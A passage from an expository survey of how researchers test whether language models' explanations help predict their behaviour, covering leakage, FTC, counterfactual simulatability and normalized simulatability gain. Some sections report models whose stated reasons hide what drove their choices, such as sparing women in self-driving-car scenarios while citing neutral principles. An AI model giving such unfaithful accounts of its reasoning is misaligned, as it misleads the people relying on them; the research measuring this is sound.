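The trivial code did harm because the student learned to focus on the opening of each review. But a trivial code can still raise a student's score. After 4,000 reviews, another student scored 71.1% without highlights, 75.8% with random ones and 77.4% with the trivial code. That student also had to predict the highlights, and this extra exercise may have helped it regardless of what the highlights contained. Explanations therefore need to be compared with random ones as well as with none.

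Explanations also help most when examples are scarce. When people highlighted the words, one student's gain shrank from 6 points after 600 reviews to about 3 after 1,200. Under this method, an explanation's value depends on the student and on how many examples it has had, and Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over several students.

Explanations that help a student model may not help people. In the same study, 30 online workers studied 40 explained reviews and predicted the teacher's output on 20 others. Workers shown random highlights got 75% right, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME, but the differences weren't statistically significant. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) cites this mismatch and argues that an automated test should give the simulator the same information a person would get.

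Pruthi and colleagues tested only highlighted words and left free text for later, because a sentence and a set of highlights may carry different amounts of information. *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023) used a similar design with written explanations. A weaker language model saw some questions with a stronger model's explanations and then answered new ones without help, and its accuracy rose from 55% to 61.6%. But this measured accuracy at the task itself, which can improve without the student learning to predict where its teacher goes wrong.

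Information can leak through the training examples even when the test items have no explanations. *ConSim* uses such a test and sometimes replaces class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator can't just do the task itself. Poché and colleagues added a mock method whose only "concept" for each class is the class's real name. For example, it might tell the simulator that Class_0 goes with "surgeon", which reveals nothing about how the explained model recognises surgeons. When the labels were disguised, the mock method beat every real concept method they tested. Disguising the names inside the explanations wouldn't fully help, because synonyms would give them away, so they recommend including such a mock method as a baseline whenever the labels are anonymous. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no reasoning before they answered, so larger ones may make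 better use of real explanations.

Sia and colleagues test explanations without a simulator. They object that replacing the simulator can change the score even if the explained model and its explanation stay the same, as happened to LAS with RoBERTa. Their method turns the explanation into a new question for the explained model. Suppose the model predicts that a picture implies "The dog is barking at the girl", and its explanation is that the dog is an animal. A program changes the hypothesis to "The animal is barking at the girl". If the model no longer predicts entailment, its explanation doesn't match its behaviour. The model doesn't receive the explanation during this check, so a leaked label can't help it. The method suits e-SNLI, where many explanations state a simple relation between two things. Jiang and colleagues doubt that it would work for most other tasks, because free-text explanations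 are usually too complex to translate into logic.

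## Predicting the model's answers to other questions

Another way to deal with leakage is to test an explanation on inputs other than the one it explains. A reader who believes the bank's model rejected an applicant because of her two late payments will expect it to reject another applicant with two late payments. The bank can then run the model on that person's application to check the prediction.

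### Letting logic make the prediction

In Sia and colleagues' method, a program rewrites the hypothesis according to the explanation, as in the dog and animal example, and the model being explained labels the new hypothesis. The label the model should give depends on the original label. In the invented examples below, the premise is a photograph of a man running. Sia and colleagues also used photographs as premises in their main tests.

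| Original label | Hypothesis | Explanation | New hypothesis | Expected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A man is running | A man is a person | A person is running | Entailment |
| Contradiction | A man is sleeping | Sleeping is not running | A man is running | Entailment |
| Neutral | A man is running home | Running does not imply running home | (a) A man is running; (b) A man is running home | (a) Entailment; (b) Neutral |

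The score is called FTC, for faithfulness through counterfactuals:

FTC = 1 − distance between the model's prediction and the expected label

In the simplest version, the distance is 0 if the model gives the expected label and 1 if it doesn't. Other versions use the probabilities the model assigns to the three labels.

The expected labels are right only if the explanation contains the whole reason for the original label. Suppose the man in the photograph is running on a beach, and the hypothesis is that a man is sleeping on a sofa. "Sleeping is not running" is a good reason to call this a contradiction, but it leaves out the difference in location. The new hypothesis, that a man is running on a sofa, still contradicts the photograph, so the explanation fails the test. Sia and colleagues accept this and regard such incomplete explanations as partly unfaithful.

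Rewriting real sentences is also harder than swapping one word for another. With the hypothesis "the boy is outside" and an explanation that tire swings are usually outside, a naive substitution produces "the boy is a tire swing". Sia and colleagues had a language model do the rewriting, guided by 20 examples for each label.

To check the score, Sia and colleagues had people write and label new hypotheses, then tested whether FTC was higher where the explained model agreed with people's labels than where it disagreed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the versions of FTC scored 0.58 to 0.75, and LAS scored 0.41 to 0.59. These figures exclude items where people's labels differed from the ones logic predicted. When the researchers put those items back, the results were negative. They attribute this to poor human explanations, which are common in this dataset.

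FTC did do better than LAS at detecting explanations that weren't based on the input. When the program that wrote the explanations was given only the label, without the photograph or the hypothesis, FTC fell, as it should, from 0.126 to −0.245, while LAS rose slightly, from 0.047 to 0.068.

Since nobody reads the explanations in this method, a high score shows that they agree with the model's behaviour, but not that a person could use them to predict it.

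### A sandwich in Casablanca

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) brought the reader back into the test in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, partly to avoid leakage. (This is a different Chen from the one who led the work on REV.) They also pointed out that people don't want to read an explanation for every input to understand a model, so a useful explanation has to help them understand how the model handles inputs they haven't seen.

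In the paper's main example, GPT-4 answers yes to the question "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" It explains that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca too, but GPT-4 says that it isn't. The explanation is correct and sensible, but it gives the reader a false idea of how GPT-4 answers questions.

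Chen and colleagues call the reader's expectations a mental model and write it as a function *h*. For a new question *x′*, *h*(*x′*) is the answer the reader expects from the explained model, or ⊥ if the reader cannot tell. Questions marked ⊥ are "unsimulatable" and drop out of the score. Simulation precision is the share of correct predictions among the rest:

precision = simulatable questions where *h*(*x′*) is the model's actual answer ÷ all simulatable questions

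The table applies this to the BLT explanation. The first row is the real example, and the others are invented.

| New question | Reader expects | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? | Yes | No |
| Is it hard to buy a ham sandwich in Casablanca? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it hard to find bacon in Marrakesh? | Yes | Yes |
| Is pork commonly eaten in Morocco? | No | No |
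| Is it easy to find a café in Casablanca? | Cannot tell | Yes |

The reader can predict an answer to four of the questions and gets three right, so precision is 3 ÷ 4 = 75%. The café question doesn't count, whatever the model answers.

On its own, precision would reward explanations that say very little. If GPT-4 had explained only that BLTs are rare in Casablanca, the reader could have predicted its answers to rewordings of the original question and not much else, but those predictions would nearly all have been right. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure how varied the simulatable questions are:

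generality = 1 − average similarity between two simulatable questions

One of the three measures of similarity is the number of words two questions share divided by the number of different words in both, ignoring words like "is" and "the". The pork belly and Marrakesh questions share two of their seven different words, "hard" and "find", so their similarity is 2 ÷ 7, or 0.29. The average over all six pairs of simulatable questions in the table is 0.13, which gives a generality of 0.87. The other two measures are BLEU and a comparison of numerical representations of the sentences.

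A general explanation isn't necessarily true. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it also lets a reader predict answers about Christians, Americans and children. But those predictions will be wrong if the model answers as though these people do eat meat.

### Deciding when the reader can tell

People disagree about whether an explanation lets them predict an answer. One model explained that a monkey wouldn't outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some people who judged this explanation said it helps a reader predict whether the model thinks turtles can outlive sharks, because it shows that the model compares lifespans. Others said it doesn't help, because it doesn't mention turtles or sharks.

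Chen and colleagues tried to reduce such disagreements by treating simulation as an entailment task, like the one in e-SNLI. The reader judges whether the original question, answer and explanation together imply an answer to the new question. Suppose a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks. Pigs are omnivores, so this implies that pigs can use chopsticks. If the explanation is only that omnivores can eat meat, it implies nothing about chopsticks, and the reader should answer "cannot tell".

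Readers also had to accept the model's claims even if these were false. If it claimed that an elephant weighs one pound, they should expect it to answer that a tiger would beat an elephant in a fight. For facts that the explanation left out, they had to assume that the model's answers would match the truth, which they could look up. For example, a model might explain that a 22-kilometre mountain on Mars would stick out of the Mariana Trench because the trench is 11 kilometres deep. If the next question was about the Japan Trench, the reader could look up its depth (about 8 kilometres) and predict that the model would answer yes.

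The readers were online workers who had answered at least nine of eleven practice questions correctly. Even with this screening, the three workers who judged each new question agreed only moderately.

### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of the leading models of 2023, on two datasets. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that require several facts to answer. Stanford Human Preference has online posts with two replies each, and the model must pick the more helpful reply. Developers use such judgements to train other models.

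The same two models wrote the new inputs, ten for each StrategyQA explanation and six for each preference explanation. They were asked for inputs whose outcome someone could guess from the explanation, but readers could predict an answer for only about 59% of the StrategyQA questions. On the preference data, GPT-4 made the predictions instead of the readers, because it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

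| Precision | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Human preference | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

GPT-4's explanations were about 6 points more precise than GPT-3.5's. Averaged over the two models, chains of thought and post-hoc explanations differed by only about one point on each dataset, with post-hoc explanations ahead on StrategyQA and chains of thought ahead on the preference data. The paper's text reverses these leads from its table, but they are too small to matter. Chen and colleagues had expected chains of thought to do better because they come before the answer. The similar scores fit the suspicion that neither kind of explanation closely follows the computation behind the answer, though Chen and colleagues say more experiments are needed.

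The generality of explanations was almost unrelated to their precision, with all correlations below 0.05, so a developer can't assume that improving one will improve the other. Precision was also unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation.

For the 2024 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues had people write explanations of their own answers and then answer the new questions. These explanations had a precision of 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4's on the same examples. This suggests that better explanations than GPT-4's are possible on this task, but the comparison may favour people, because someone who has just written an explanation can remember it and try to give answers consistent with it.

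### A score without a baseline

Precision measures how well readers predict the model's answers with the explanation. Chen and colleagues didn't test how well readers predict them without it, so the simulation gain is unknown, as Mayne and colleagues point out.

The missing baseline could be high. On StrategyQA, the models answered the original questions correctly 75.9% of the time on average, so someone who ignored the explanations and looked up the correct answers would have predicted about 76% of the models' answers. The average precision was 79.8%, but it was measured on new questions, which may be easier or harder, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much the explanations helped. Still, explanations that add very little could have a precision of 80%.

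On the preference data, the correct answers would have been a poorer guide to the models' answers, which matched people's choices only 66.7% of the time. The average precision was still 89%. Chen and colleagues conclude that easier tasks don't necessarily have more precise explanations, and suggest that precision depends on how complex the model's decision process is. A simpler possibility is that many of the new examples had an obvious winner. In one example from the instructions, somebody asks how to print a design on a T-shirt. One reply describes a method in detail, and the other suggests looking for YouTube videos. Most people would guess which reply a model prefers without reading its explanation of an earlier choice.

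Chen and colleagues ran one check on whether the score depends on the explanations. They took StrategyQA questions that the model had answered correctly and forced it to write an explanation for the opposite answer. The precision of these forced explanations was 38.2%, compared with 83.4% for the normal ones.

The 45-point difference shows that readers used the explanations, but it doesn't show how much the normal ones helped compared with no explanation. If readers would have scored 80% without any explanation, the normal ones raised their score by 3 points and the misleading ones lowered it by 42. If they would have scored 50%, the normal ones raised it by 33.

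A fair comparison with a baseline without explanations needs the same questions in both rounds and a guess on each, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment. This is because which questions count as simulatable depends on the explanation, and a reader who hasn't seen one might answer "cannot tell" to almost everything. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanation methods, had a control condition without explanations, and none of the four methods tested on it beat that control on average. Hong and Roth later added a round without explanations to the StrategyQA test in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, and people's gains from the explanations were small.

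The score also depends on who chooses the questions. Chen and colleagues note that language models probably don't produce every question an explanation bears on, and that the people who use a model should decide which inputs matter to them. For the bank, an explanation would be precise if it helped predict decisions on realistic applications.

### The hummingbird, the pea and the dollar bill

A prediction can fail even if the model reasons exactly as it said it did. In one example from Chen and colleagues' instructions for writing new questions, the model says that a bee hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea 1 gram, so they don't balance on a scale. The new question is whether a pea would balance a dollar bill. A dollar bill weighs about 1 gram, so the reader should expect the model to say yes.

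Now suppose the explained model puts the weight of a dollar bill at 3 grams. It compares the weights, as its explanation suggested, and answers no. The reader's prediction counts as wrong, which lowers the explanation's precision, even though the model followed its stated reasoning. Mayne and colleagues object that questions like this mainly test whether the reader and the model have the same factual knowledge.

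A correct prediction can also wrongly count in favour of an explanation that had nothing to do with the answer. The model might answer yes, as predicted, because its training data stated that a pea and a dollar bill weigh the same, without comparing any weights.

Chen and colleagues knew about this problem, but they let readers use human knowledge because finding out what the model believes for every new question would be slow and difficult. They suggest that readers could learn some of the model's beliefs by asking it follow-up questions.

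The pork belly question is much less open to the objection, because applying GPT-4's explanation to it requires only the fact that pork belly is pork, which GPT-4 surely knows. The failure is therefore better evidence against the explanation than a wrong guess about a dollar bill would be. But the published precision scores combine both kinds of failure, so readers can't tell how often GPT-4 departed from its stated reasoning and how often it just had a fact wrong. Differences in factual knowledge may also explain the advantage of human explanations, since people share more everyday knowledge with the readers than GPT-4 does.

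One remedy is to ask about inputs that need no new facts. Mayne and colleagues use pairs of descriptions, such as two patient profiles, that differ in at most two features. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* describes a test that keeps the same passage of text and changes only the question about it. These tests isolate the stated reasoning better, but they are less demanding. A reader who can predict a model's answer for an otherwise identical patient ten years older may still be unable to predict its answer for a very different patient.

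### When many answers are acceptable

All these tests assume the model picks from a few fixed answers. If it writes a summary or gives advice, even a reader with a perfect explanation couldn't predict the exact words. Chen and colleagues suggested showing readers the real output among several fake ones and asking them to pick it out. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, instead asked whether the explanation narrows down what the output will contain.

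Suppose a model explains that its summaries include the key event. Given an article about the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics, a reader can't know how the summary will begin, but can expect it to mention the ceremony. The reader's mental model gives a set of possible outputs instead of a single answer, and ideally one would check whether the actual output is in that set.

Nobody can list every acceptable summary, so Limpijankit and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo break each explanation into small pieces, which they call atomic units. A new input is simulatable if all the units apply to it. Precision is then

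precision = units of the explanation that appear in the new output ÷ all units of the explanation

An explanation might list the key event, a quotation, a date and the background as things a summary will include. If the new article contains all four, a summary that leaves out only the date scores 3 ÷ 4 = 75%.

Medical advice needs an extra step, because a symptom in the question corresponds to a recommendation in the answer. GPT-4 Turbo therefore sorted the units into patient details and suggestions. If the details appear in the new question, the suggestions should appear in the new answer.

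Limpijankit and colleagues used news articles and questions from a Taiwanese health website. Students checked GPT-4 Turbo's outputs in the smaller experiment, and GPT-4 Turbo checked the outputs of three other models in the larger one. The table gives the average precision.

| Explained model | Summaries, chain of thought | Summaries, post-hoc | Medical advice, chain of thought | Medical advice, post-hoc |
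|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (checked by students) | 81% | 89% | 51% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93% | 84% | 48% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 78% | 46% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 | 74% | 66% | 56% | 66% |

Generality was also higher for summaries, at 0.49 to 0.67, than for medical advice, at 0.19 to 0.26. This difference comes partly from the instructions, which told the models to keep their explanations of summaries abstract and warned of a heavy penalty for mentioning the article's topic. Explanations of medical advice, however, had to start from the patient's details.

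Limpijankit and colleagues attribute the difference in precision to the kind of task. Summarising is a skill, and a model can describe its method in terms that also apply to other articles. Medical advice depends on knowledge stored in the model, and a small change in the question can call for a different answer. For example, a model might advise someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly and train less hard. If the person adds that they just started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model may tell them to stop taking it.

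That second answer would lower the precision score, because the suggestions have changed even though every detail from the first question is still there. But it is good advice, and it doesn't show that the first explanation was false. The explanation didn't list everything that could have changed the answer, but hardly any explanation of medical advice could. Sia and colleagues had the same difficulty with the man on the sofa.

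Measurement errors may account for another part of the difference. GPT-4 Turbo broke down 96% of the explanations of summaries correctly, but only 57% of the medical ones. It once listed heat-induced asthma as a symptom the patient had reported, when it was a possible cause. Only 52 of the 90 new medical questions it wrote were simulatable, compared with 74 of 76 articles. Limpijankit and colleagues blame the low scores on the model's behaviour, because precision rose to 100% when they gave the model its earlier explanation and had it answer accordingly. This shows that answers that follow the explanation can score well, but it doesn't show that the new questions always called for the same advice.

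This study didn't have a baseline for the high summary scores either. It needed one because almost any summary of a news article mentions the key event, so a reader could predict that much without an explanation. An explanation stating that the summary will leave out all quotations would be a better test, because few readers would expect that otherwise.

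## How well recent language models' explanations predict their behaviour

In January 2026, Mayne and colleagues ran experiments on 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Unlike the study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, these experiments had a baseline without explanations. On average, every model's explanations improved predictions of its behaviour. But some models were easier to predict than others even without explanations, so the researchers wanted a score that accounted for this.

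### Dividing the gain by the room for improvement

A simulator that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from an explanation, while one that is right 70% of the time can gain 30. Mayne and colleagues divide the simulation gain by this maximum and call the result normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

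A rise from 70% to 79% then gets the same score as a rise from 90% to 93%:

(0.79 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30

(0.93 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 0.03 ÷ 0.10 = 0.30

In both cases the simulator makes 30% fewer mistakes. The loan reader who went from 70% to 85% accuracy made half as many mistakes as before, which is an NSG of 0.50. A score of 1 means that every prediction was right with the explanations, and 0 means that the explanations made no difference to accuracy. Explanations that lower accuracy get a negative score, which can go far below −1. For example, a fall from 90% to 70% gives −2.

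The score becomes unstable when the baseline is high, because its denominator is then small. Suppose the test has 100 applicants and, with the explanations, the simulator gets one more right by luck. NSG rises from 0.30 to 0.33 with the 70% baseline and from 0.30 to 0.40 with the 90% baseline. With a 98% baseline, a single applicant moves the score by 0.50. A test on a very predictable model therefore needs many more items to be equally reliable.

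NSG can also fall because a model has become easier to predict. In *Self-CTRL*, researchers trained a model to behave more in line with the rules it had stated. A simulator that hadn't seen the rules then predicted the model's behaviour with 78.5% accuracy, up from 73.0% before the training, which left less room for the rules to improve its predictions.

### Two patients who differ in one or two details

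Mayne and colleagues used questions with two possible answers from seven sources. In six of them, the explained model read a short description of a person and predicted heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, resignation from a job, an income above $50,000, or a decision to open a savings deposit. In the seventh, Moral Machines, the model chose which group of people would die after a self-driving car's brakes failed.

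Each of the seven sources supplied 1,000 pairs of descriptions that differ in at most two features. For the six sources about individuals, both descriptions come from actual rows in the dataset. Earlier researchers had changed one feature at a time, which can create people who couldn't exist, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. The researchers generated the car scenarios, since these don't come from a table, and paired those with the same kinds of characters.

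The explained model gave its answer, a detailed assessment and a list of the most important factors. The simulator received the first description, the model's answer to it and the second description. It then predicted the model's answer to the second description, both with and without the explanation. Five language models served as simulators: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B.

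Unlike in the StrategyQA test, knowing the correct answers wouldn't have helped a simulator much, because the explained models' average accuracy ranged from 39% to 67% on the six datasets that have correct answers.

The baseline simulator sees the model's first answer, which affects the ranking. Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model tested, gives the same answer to almost every question in a dataset, so a simulator that has seen one answer can already predict most of the others, and an explanation can add little. Its explanations had the lowest NSG of all. When Mayne and colleagues changed the baseline so that the simulator saw only the second description, this model went from the smallest gain in the Qwen 3 family to the largest.

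### A third fewer mistakes at best

The table gives results for ten of the 18 models, averaged over the five simulators. The last column is the share of explanations for which all five simulators made the wrong prediction.

| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five simulators wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
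| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

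Over all 18 models, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model that can run on a laptop, scored highest. In the Qwen 3 family, NSG rose with model size across all six sizes, but among the commercial models size made no consistent difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.8%, above the larger Opus, and Gemini 3 Flash scored above Gemini 3 Pro. More reasoning before the answer raised Claude Sonnet's score slightly but didn't raise GPT-5.2's. It seems that a model must be moderately capable to write useful explanations, and that further capability adds little.

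The subject of the questions mattered more. Average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the car scenarios, where the explanations of all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B scored −30% there. On a set of questions about social stereotypes, Qwen 3 32B scored only 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B only 2.9%. Models may explain ethical choices less well than medical ones, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to establish that.

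How much explanations help also depends on the simulator. Explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as a simulator from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. Qwen's gain is still larger after normalizing for its lower baseline, with an NSG of 34% compared with 23% for Gemini. However, the simulators largely agreed on which models wrote the more useful explanations.

Part of the gain comes from fewer false predictions of change. When the explained model gave the same answer to both descriptions, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 17% and 12%. A simulator given two nearly identical patients may treat the difference between them as important, and an explanation that mentions other factors corrects this. An explanation can provide this useful information about the model without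 revealing much about how the model weighs those factors.

### When every simulator is wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict wrongly when given it. The name is a little strong, because all five might also have been wrong without it.

In one scenario, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue into a barrier, killing two male doctors, a male executive and another man inside it. Or it could make the car swerve and kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. It explained that both options killed four people and that keeping to the current path "is generally preferred over swerving". When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, and its explanation appealed to a principle against actively causing harm.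 Both models spared the women each time, which a reader would not expect from either explanation.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned more than $50,000. Its explanation gave her occupation as the main reason and didn't mention race or marital status. For a Black, divorced woman with the same job, education and hours, the model predicted an income of $50,000 or less. Because the two women differed in both race and marital status, the example doesn't show which of them mattered.

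The income data as a whole don't support the impression from such cases that models hide their use of sensitive characteristics. The simulators were no more likely to be unanimously wrong when race, sex or age changed than when it stayed the same. They were unanimously wrong more often when education or occupation changed. In the breast cancer data, unanimous errors were 1.83 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy.

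Some prediction errors are unavoidable however good the explanation is, because a model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. To measure this effect, Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal simulator that always predicts the model's most likely answer. It would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' explanations achieved 35.6% and 34.9%, so random variation accounts for only 22 of the 64 points between Qwen's score and a perfect one, and 9 of the 65 for Gemma. The ideal simulator is a demanding standard, though, because it is given the most likely answer to every question in advance.

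Random variation can also make a true explanation look false. In another car scenario, GPT-5.2's explanation was that its choice between two equally bad outcomes was arbitrary. If that is true, the model might well choose differently next time, but the test has only one answer to each question, which isn't enough to check this.

### Another model's explanation of the same answer

An explanation could help a simulator without containing anything specific to the model that wrote it. For example, any sensible paragraph about heart disease might remind the simulator which symptoms matter. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer to the same question. They also excluded simulators from the explainer's own family.

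| Family of the explained model | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations did better in every family, and all five differences are statistically significant but small. With baseline accuracy around 70%, a difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG is about half a point to just over one point of accuracy. Between 88% and 95% of the NSG remains after the swap.

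One example illustrates the remaining part. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. In its explanation, GPT-5.2 put most weight on how recently she had joined, while Claude stressed her low pay and junior position given her age and degree. For a second employee, who had been at the company longer and had a higher degree but was otherwise the same, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Claude that she would leave. All five simulators predicted each model's answer about the second employee correctly when given that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when given the other model's.

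Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer can't get. The advantage doesn't depend only on a model's access to its hidden reasoning text, because it also appeared in the Gemma models, which write none, and in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off.

The test follows an earlier experiment in *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples to predict features of its own responses, such as the second character or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. They trained GPT-4o on the same kind of examples to predict Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. When the two swapped roles, GPT-4o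 predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't make it as accurate as Llama at predicting Llama.

Neither model could reliably predict features of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story it would write. The advantage disappeared on a question closer to explaining a decision, whether Llama would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

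Binder and colleagues set a harder standard than the explanation swap does, because their outside model had learned from thousands of examples of the target's behaviour. In the swap, the other model has only given the same answer to one question, and it explains its own answer without having seen the explained model do anything else. An observer who had studied GPT-5.2's past predictions might have noticed how much length of service affected them, and written a better explanation than GPT-5.2 did.

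A model can also describe itself better than others do without examining its own workings. If GPT-5.2 has learned to associate recent arrivals with resignations, that association will influence both its prediction and any explanation it writes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a finding that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself. If this is why self-explanations work better, GPT-5 mini's explanations might help someone predict GPT-5.2 almost as well as GPT-5.2's own do. The swap didn't test this, because the substitute explanations all came from other model families.

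Later results are mixed on whether models have privileged access to their own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign of privileged access. But *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that when a model is trained to describe itself, its descriptions can track changes in its behaviour that its training examples don't reflect. The swap therefore shows that explanations carry some information specific to the model that wrote them, but not how that information got there.

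### How the follow-up question changes the result

The pairs of patients all differ in the same way, by a feature or two. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth kept the explanations fixed and varied the kind of follow-up question. They used StrategyQA and explained three older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Language models wrote three sets of follow-up questions, and the other four sets changed the original question in a particular way:

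- They replaced a key term with a related one, such as "car" with "sports car".
- They made a quantity or degree stronger or weaker, so that "all birds" became "some birds".
- They added relevant facts to the question.
- They imagined a condition that should reverse the answer. For example, the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan, but would it if the sea were 4,000 metres higher?

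Two language models acted as simulators, and 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to a subset of the questions. The table shows accuracy without and with GPT-4's explanations. The figures for GPT-4.1, the stronger simulator, cover only chains of thought, while people saw both chains of thought and post-hoc explanations.

| Follow-up question | GPT-4.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Related term | 34.8% → 49.9% | 76% → 80% |
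| Stronger or weaker wording | 32.9% → 56.3% | 82% → 84% |
| Added facts | 82.2% → 83.2% | 76% → 82% |
| Imagined condition | 53.0% → 71.6% | 36% → 40% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 48.8% → 69.3% | 56% → 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 66.0% → 80.9% | 46% → 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 60.2% → 78.2% | 58% → 58% |

With GPT-4.1 as the simulator, the same explanations improve predictions by 23 points on one set of questions and 1 point on another. Added facts often make the answer obvious, so the explanation doesn't help. Reporting only one row of this table could make GPT-4's explanations look excellent or useless, depending on the row.

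Explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker simulator, GPT-3.5, by about 30 points, compared with 15 for GPT-4.1, averaged over all the explained models and question types. Chains of thought and post-hoc explanations were about equally useful to each simulator.

These gains are much larger than the ones Mayne and colleagues found, but a scoring rule inflates them. The language models could decline to predict, and Hong and Roth counted this as a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 scored only 33% on questions with stronger or weaker wording, where people scored 82%, because it declined to predict on 61% of them. When it did predict, it was right 84% of the time.

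Explanations mostly led the simulators to decline fewer questions. On the questions that GPT-4 wrote, GPT-4's chains of thought raised GPT-3.5's score as a simulator from 47.6% to 80.7%. But the share of questions GPT-3.5 answered also rose, from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy on those it answered rose only from 84% to 88%. If a coin toss had replaced each declined answer, its score would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points, or half the original gain. The same adjustment reduces GPT-4.1's gain on these questions from 15 points to 7.

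### More confident and hardly more accurate

The 28 people were student volunteers, most of whom used language models regularly, and they had to guess every time. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. That is about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be due to chance.

Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Some of this increase may come from familiarity, since they had already seen the questions in the round without explanations. But people who become far more confident and barely more accurate are worse off if they act on that confidence. For example, a loan officer who feels sure how a model would treat an applicant might not run the application through it to check.

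The participants also wrote down their reasons, which show when explanations helped. People predicted well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. One explanation described programmes that provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. In other cases, the follow-up question changed a condition the explanation hadn't discussed, so people had to guess.

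Explanations also led people away from correct predictions. One persuasive explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant reasonably but wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

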